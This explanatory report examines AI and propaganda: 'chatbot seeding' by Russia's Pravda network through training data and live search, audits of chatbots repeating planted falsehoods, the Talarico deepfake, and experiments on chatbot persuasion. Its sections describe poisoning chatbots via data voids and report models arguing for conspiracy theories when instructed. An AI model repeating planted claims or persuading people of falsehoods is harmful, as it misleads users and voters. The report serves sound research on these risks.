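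A planted claim can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is through training, when a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If many pages repeat a claim, the model may learn to repeat it. This route is slow because the pages must exist before training and get past the developer's filters, but the effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

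The other route is live search. When a user asks about something recent, the chatbot searches for web pages on the subject and summarises them. A planted page can affect answers within hours, but only until better pages appear or the search engine drops it. "Chatbot seeding", often called "LLM grooming", means publishing claims in bulk in the hope of exploiting either route.

Search helps propagandists most in a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. By inventing a name, the propagandists had in effect made their own data void. Reliable outlets had never written about Hansen, so a search for his name and "F-16" would have found mostly the false story. Sadeghi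 shows chatbots from You.com and Meta repeating it as fact.

The Pravda network is the campaign most closely associated with chatbot seeding. Its websites pose as news outlets and republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An American Sunlight Project study, summarised by Daily Declaration (2025), estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day. That is more than 100 times DCWeekly's daily output, though none of Pravda's articles are original. The network had at least 150 domains in 46 languages, and by 2026 Decode39 put the number of sites at nearly 300.

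Sadeghi, who edits coverage of AI and foreign influence at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, believes the network exists mainly to influence search engines and AI models, because it does little to attract human readers. There is some evidence that Russian propagandists want this. John Mark Dougan is an American fugitive in Moscow linked to 167 fake local news sites that NewsGuard identified. In January 2025, he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan was describing an ambition, and his remark does not show that Pravda's many articles achieve it.

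### How often chatbots repeat them

NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper by researchers in Manchester and Bern in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a rate of only 5%.

| | NewsGuard, June 2024 | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Manchester and Bern, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | Stories from Dougan's fake local news sites | 15 falsehoods spread by Pravda | Claims spread by Pravda, some widely debunked and some obscure |
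| Chatbots | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 57 | Full set not published | 13, repeated to give 416 answers |
| Answers that repeated a falsehood | 32% | 33% | 5% |

Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported the first audit, in which chatbots often cited Dougan's sites as if they were real local newspapers. In the second audit, they often cited Pravda directly.

The Manchester and Bern researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They entered each prompt 32 times, using four sessions of each chatbot in each of two countries. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's March audit, three concerned broad claims that major media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a falsehood. Pravda sites appeared among the sources of 34 answers, almost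 all from Copilot, but only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 included a warning that the claims were unverified or connected to disinformation, while the remainder presented Pravda's claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

The choice of questions can explain only part of the gap between 5% and 33%. NewsGuard asked about obscure claims, but ten of the 13 prompts in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* were also narrow. Even if all 21 bad answers came from the five NewsGuard prompts, which produced 160 answers, the rate for those prompts would be 13%.

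The rest of the gap probably has several causes. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including smaller ones such as You.com and Mistral's Le Chat, and Sadeghi gives examples of their failures. NewsGuard and the Manchester and Bern researchers also scored answers differently. The researchers complain that NewsGuard counted some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation, and that it worded prompts to get past safety filters. Some companies may also have changed their systems after the March report. In May, NewsGuard found that several chatbots had stopped citing Pravda, though they still repeated Russian claims from other sites. Without NewsGuard's full prompts and scoring rules, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

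Neither rate is very precise. The 416 answers came from asking 13 questions repeatedly, and three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict nearly every time. Two-thirds of the bad answers came from Gemini. NewsGuard also sells a product that protects AI models against false claims, so it has an interest in finding many of them.

The two sides disagree more about the cause. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from the narrow prompts, not the three broad ones. The Manchester and Bern researchers take this as evidence for data voids and against seeding, because successful seeding should produce Pravda citations on all kinds of subjects. This conclusion seems too strong, because a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would have the best chance on subjects that nobody else covers. The same pattern would therefore appear if Pravda filled the voids on purpose. The researchers accept that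 some voids may be artificial.

Their results do show that volume alone did not get Pravda cited on the well-covered subjects they tested. Consistent with this, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek identified the massacre of civilians in Bucha as a Russian atrocity when NewsGuard's analysts asked about it. In live search, then, Pravda's millions of articles probably help mainly by giving it more chances to be the only source on an obscure subject. Neither group separately tested whether the articles influence chatbots through training, for example by asking the same questions with search switched off.

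Data voids are more common in some languages than in others. NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and other testers found them especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

All these figures are shares of answers to questions that researchers chose, so they do not show how often users ask such questions. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them asked about a story that only Pravda covers, and a third got a false answer, that would be 3,000 people a week. If one in a thousand asked, it would be 300,000. Only the AI companies have the data to tell which is closer, because chatbot conversations, unlike social media posts, are not public.

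### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections and the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online. In it, a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, falsely accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported the next day that the man whose identity the video used had denied being the speaker. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that the video was probably AI-generated. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had spread a very similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

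This video did find an audience on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that more than 850,000 people viewed it on the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The viewer count probably overstates how many people paid attention, since social media platforms count a view after very little watching. Even so, this one video got more attention than most of the AI campaigns that published thousands of items.

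Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, also repeated it, but the pages it cited did not mention the accusation.

The chatbots most likely found the claim through live search rather than in their training data, because developers do not retrain these models overnight. Fact-checkers had barely begun to respond at the time. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

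She also argues that chatbots let Russia reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The evidence is thin, since no one has reported how many users asked a chatbot about the rumour. Those who asked had probably already heard it, so the answer would more often confirm the rumour than introduce it. That could still matter a great deal, especially to a voter trying to check the story before believing it.

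Chatbots did much better in tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran between February and August 2026. Its researchers used the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers to put false claims to six chatbots, such as that voting machines were rigged or that noncitizens voted in large numbers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed. They made smaller mistakes, however. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

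The main difference is the age of the claims. Journalists, courts and election officials have spent years rebutting the story about voting machines, so a model's training data and search results both contain many corrections. The accusation against Talarico was a day old. The Brennan Center also tested whether chatbots would agree with a conspiracy theory, while NewsGuard asked them whether an accusation existed. A chatbot that is good at rejecting conspiracy theories may still answer NewsGuard's kind of question badly.

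A voter who doubted the video itself might not have got much help from a chatbot either. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. For new claims, Brandt recommends telling users when the available information is scarce or poorly sourced, which is simpler than detection and which many search engines already do.

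## Whether AI-made propaganda changes beliefs or trust

The fourth premise is that AI-made propaganda changes what its audience believes or whom it trusts. Reaching people doesn't guarantee either effect, and the two need separate tests. Most experiments have measured belief, often after participants read a single article.

### Single articles

By 2021, language models could write propaganda about as persuasive as propaganda written by people. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six short articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. They gave the model one or two sentences stating the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each main point, for example that Saudi Arabia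 had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each participant read articles on two subjects and, for comparison, answered the questions about the other four without reading anything.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
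| GPT-3's articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from the better prompts | 52.7% |

Reading one article almost doubled agreement with its claim, whether a human or GPT-3 wrote it. The last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because choosing the most successful of three articles after the survey partly selects for luck. GPT-3 made articles cheaper to produce, but without that selection they were about as persuasive as the human propagandists' articles. The later survey on DCWeekly's articles gave a similar result.

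An article's effect outside a survey is probably smaller than the 23-point jump, because few readers are likely to have had a firm opinion about Saudi money for the wall, and they answered right after reading the claim. Goldstein and colleagues told everyone at the end that the articles came from propagandists, so the study could not measure how long the effect would have lasted.

The results of other comparisons of human and AI writing differ somewhat. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted fake news equally whether a person or an AI had written it, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when an AI had written them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written fake news about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news but shared both at similar rates, around 12%.

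In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research consortium, pooled this kind of evidence in a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people found AI-generated text more credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while they grew more sceptical of fake images and video. Two of the panel's researchers, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is now the more immediate danger. They add that people often find false AI text more believable than true information.

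This trend is suggestive, but it comes from comparing studies that used different models, subjects and fakes. Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. People can also find a text credible without changing their minds about a political question. General scepticism about images does not stop a good fake from fooling someone who has no reason to suspect it. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

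### Many wordings of one claim

The RAND model depends on repetition from many apparent sources, which cannot be tested by showing people a single article. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by comparing identical posts with AI paraphrases of them.

Paraphrases might work better than copies because they look like independent opinions but still make the claim familiar, which makes it seem more true (the illusory truth effect). Readers who notice identical posts may also resent the pressure.

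Dash and colleagues collected copied tweets from two American campaigns. #StopTheSteal claimed that fraud had decided the 2020 election, and #Plandemic claimed that a secret elite was exploiting the coronavirus for money and power. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the tweets, then divided 1,200 Americans into groups that saw copies, paraphrases or control posts. In the first two groups, seven in ten posts repeated the campaign's message. The table shows how these groups differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

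| Outcome | AI paraphrases | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim, on a six-point scale | +0.13 (−0.02 to +0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to +0.16) |
| Perceived public agreement with the campaign's broad claim | +1.7 (+0.2 to +3.2) | +1.2 (−0.3 to +2.7) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.06 (−0.17 to +0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) |

Neither kind of repetition had a statistically significant effect on belief in the exact claim or in two broader ones, but the paraphrases made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign. This could matter later, because what people think others believe can influence their own opinions and behaviour.

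The experiment by Dash and colleagues does not show that paraphrases create a stronger impression of agreement than copies do. The researchers emphasise that only the paraphrases had a significant effect on perceived agreement, but the direct comparison between paraphrases and copies gave a difference of 0.5, with an interval from −1.0 to +2.0. Participants also recognised both as attempts to persuade them, with average ratings of 5.20 for paraphrases and 5.14 for copies out of a possible 6, so paraphrasing did not hide the campaign.

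The paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The experiment may have missed an effect on belief. Most participants already rejected these well-known claims, and repetition works best on claims people are unsure about. They also saw all the posts in one sitting, while repetition has more effect when it is spread over time. For now, the more practical advantage of paraphrasing is that it helps keep posts in circulation. Software for detecting AI text did little better than chance on the paraphrases. The copies also made people less willing to share, but there was no clear sign that the paraphrases did.

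### Conversations

People change their minds much more when they talk with a language model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it.

The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants started at about 55 on a belief scale from 0 to 100. Their belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories almost as effectively. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

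After the conspiracy conversations in the first experiment, a chatbot rebutted the false claims in another session, and belief fell to about six points below its starting level. This agrees with the newer research on corrections, but these participants were corrected immediately. Participants were also reluctant to pass the theories on. When they drafted social media posts before and after the conversation, arguments for a theory had little effect on what they were willing to share, while arguments against it had a large effect.

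Chatbots can also change ordinary political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about three percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model and on how the exchange works.

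Candidate preferences seem harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews an experiment that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 American election, in which chatbots increased support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the increase remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai compare this effect with that of political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the experiment, the 2,306 American participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

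AI can change people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

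The 2026 experiments also suggest that chatbots are persuasive partly because they write more, and faster, than people. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The 2025 experiments also suggest that the amount of information matters, since models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

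Volume therefore does persuade in these conversations, much as older research on the number of arguments would suggest. Pushing models to supply more facts made them less accurate, but telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. For conspiracy theories, however, Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Lying seems to help more when the conclusion is false, although a selection of true facts can still mislead.

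These results should not be applied to a flood of posts. A post gets a few seconds of attention and cannot answer an objection, so a flood has to rely on repetition and the appearance of wide agreement. A persuasive conversation needs a person to keep reading and replying, which took about nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments. At that rate, conversations with 100,000 people would take 15,000 hours of their time. AI makes the propagandist's side of the conversation almost free, but people still have to take part, which Hackenburg and Tappin's team consider a critical bottleneck.

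Chatbot seeding does not solve this problem, because a chatbot that finds a planted claim may repeat it but has no instruction to keep arguing for it. The company that runs a popular chatbot could instruct it to do so, and users have already chosen to talk to it. Propagandists without their own chatbot have to start conversations through fake accounts or text messages, which some covert operations reportedly now do with AI.

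### Doubt

If AI fakes make people distrust everything, accurate news should lose trust too. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. Some readers tried to pick out AI-generated pictures in a quiz and got only 28% of the answers right. The others answered questions about where real pictures came from.

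The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.05. (The 2025 version by Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1.) Trust fell for the Süddeutsche Zeitung as well as for TikTok and X, which is consistent with Paul's remark about a falling tide. But readers' visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% over the next three days, and about a third fewer subscribers cancelled over five months. Campante and colleagues argue that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when the alternatives get worse faster than it does.

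These readers already had a newspaper they trusted, and almost all of them paid for it. People without a trusted newspaper might respond to the same worry by ignoring the news. The rise in concern may also be temporary, since a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no difference between the groups. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can trust news less without using it less. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes a related pattern from two experiments, in which reading about misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more.

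Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed participants videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce disinformation. The participants then judged more news to be false, but they were no better at telling true stories from false ones. The most encouraging result of Valenzuela and Herasimenka's 2026 meta-analysis is that information given before exposure lowers the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, but this is a clear gain only if true news does not lose credibility as well.

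Successful deception may increase trust. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in generative AI rose slightly more when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The researchers measured trust before telling participants about the deception. People who do not notice a fake have no reason to become suspicious, so distrust is more likely to come from fakes that they recognise or hear about. Publicity about AI propaganda could therefore contribute to distrust.

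General suspicion would also help people who want to deny real evidence. A politician caught on a real recording can say that AI made it, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend". The tactic requires only that the public knows such fakes are possible. The *International AI Safety Report* presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect, so its size is uncertain.

All this evidence concerns awareness of fakes. None of these experiments tested the firehose model's claim about confusion, which would require showing people a stream of contradictory stories and then measuring their trust in a true one.

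### From experiments to elections

In these experiments, as in the older laboratory studies, participants paid attention to the propaganda and saw no competing messages, and researchers usually measured its effect within minutes. These conditions probably exaggerate the effect of a single message. They could also hide effects that build up over months or depend on hearing a claim from people one knows.

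Evidence from real elections avoids these problems but is much less precise. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay thought that fears about AI had been exaggerated, and the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan and India had seen fewer deceptive deepfakes than they expected. This is reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect, but it does not show whether AI propaganda moved a few thousand votes.

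It is too early to draw firm conclusions about the American midterms of November 2026. Linking what people saw to how they voted takes a long time, so the study of Russian Twitter posts in the 2016 election did not come out until 2023. The Talarico video's view count shows that the video spread, but not how many viewers believed it or changed their vote.

Even a careful study could miss an effect large enough to decide a close race. Suppose researchers compare 750 voters who saw a campaign with 750 who did not. Chance can produce a gap of five percentage points between groups of that size, so the researchers could not reliably distinguish a real one-point effect from chance. To detect that effect reliably, they would need almost 40,000 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after the campaign reduces the number needed, but the most exposed people are often rare, as they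 were in the 2016 study.

Doubt is even harder to measure in an election. If propaganda slowly lowered everyone's trust in the news, comparing exposed and unexposed voters would not reveal the effect. A nationwide fall in trust could also have many other causes.

Simulation is one way around these limits. *IO Factory*, released in August 2026, models a social media platform with 10,000 AI-driven "civilians". In some runs it adds 1,000 AI-driven propagandists, and the researchers compare these with otherwise identical runs without them. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, another AI model judges it, and a formula then changes the civilian's opinion:

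change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's susceptibility × repetition weight × rate for the topic × direction × the judge's confidence

The simulated campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are not estimates of effects on real people. The formula assumes that a post the judge finds persuasive will change the views of anyone who trusts its source at all. The simulation also has one propagandist for every ten civilians, a ratio no real campaign could plausibly achieve across a country, and nobody runs an opposing campaign.

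The simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and where a campaign loses its effect between publishing a post and changing an opinion. For example, support for eating insects moved as much as trust in Russia, but the simulated civilians wrote about Russia almost three times as often, so even in this simplified world the amount of talk about a subject was a poor guide to how far opinions had moved. To turn the simulation into a forecast, researchers would have to replace its assumed values with measurements from real audiences, such as how much people trust an unfamiliar account and how quickly they tire of a repeated claim.
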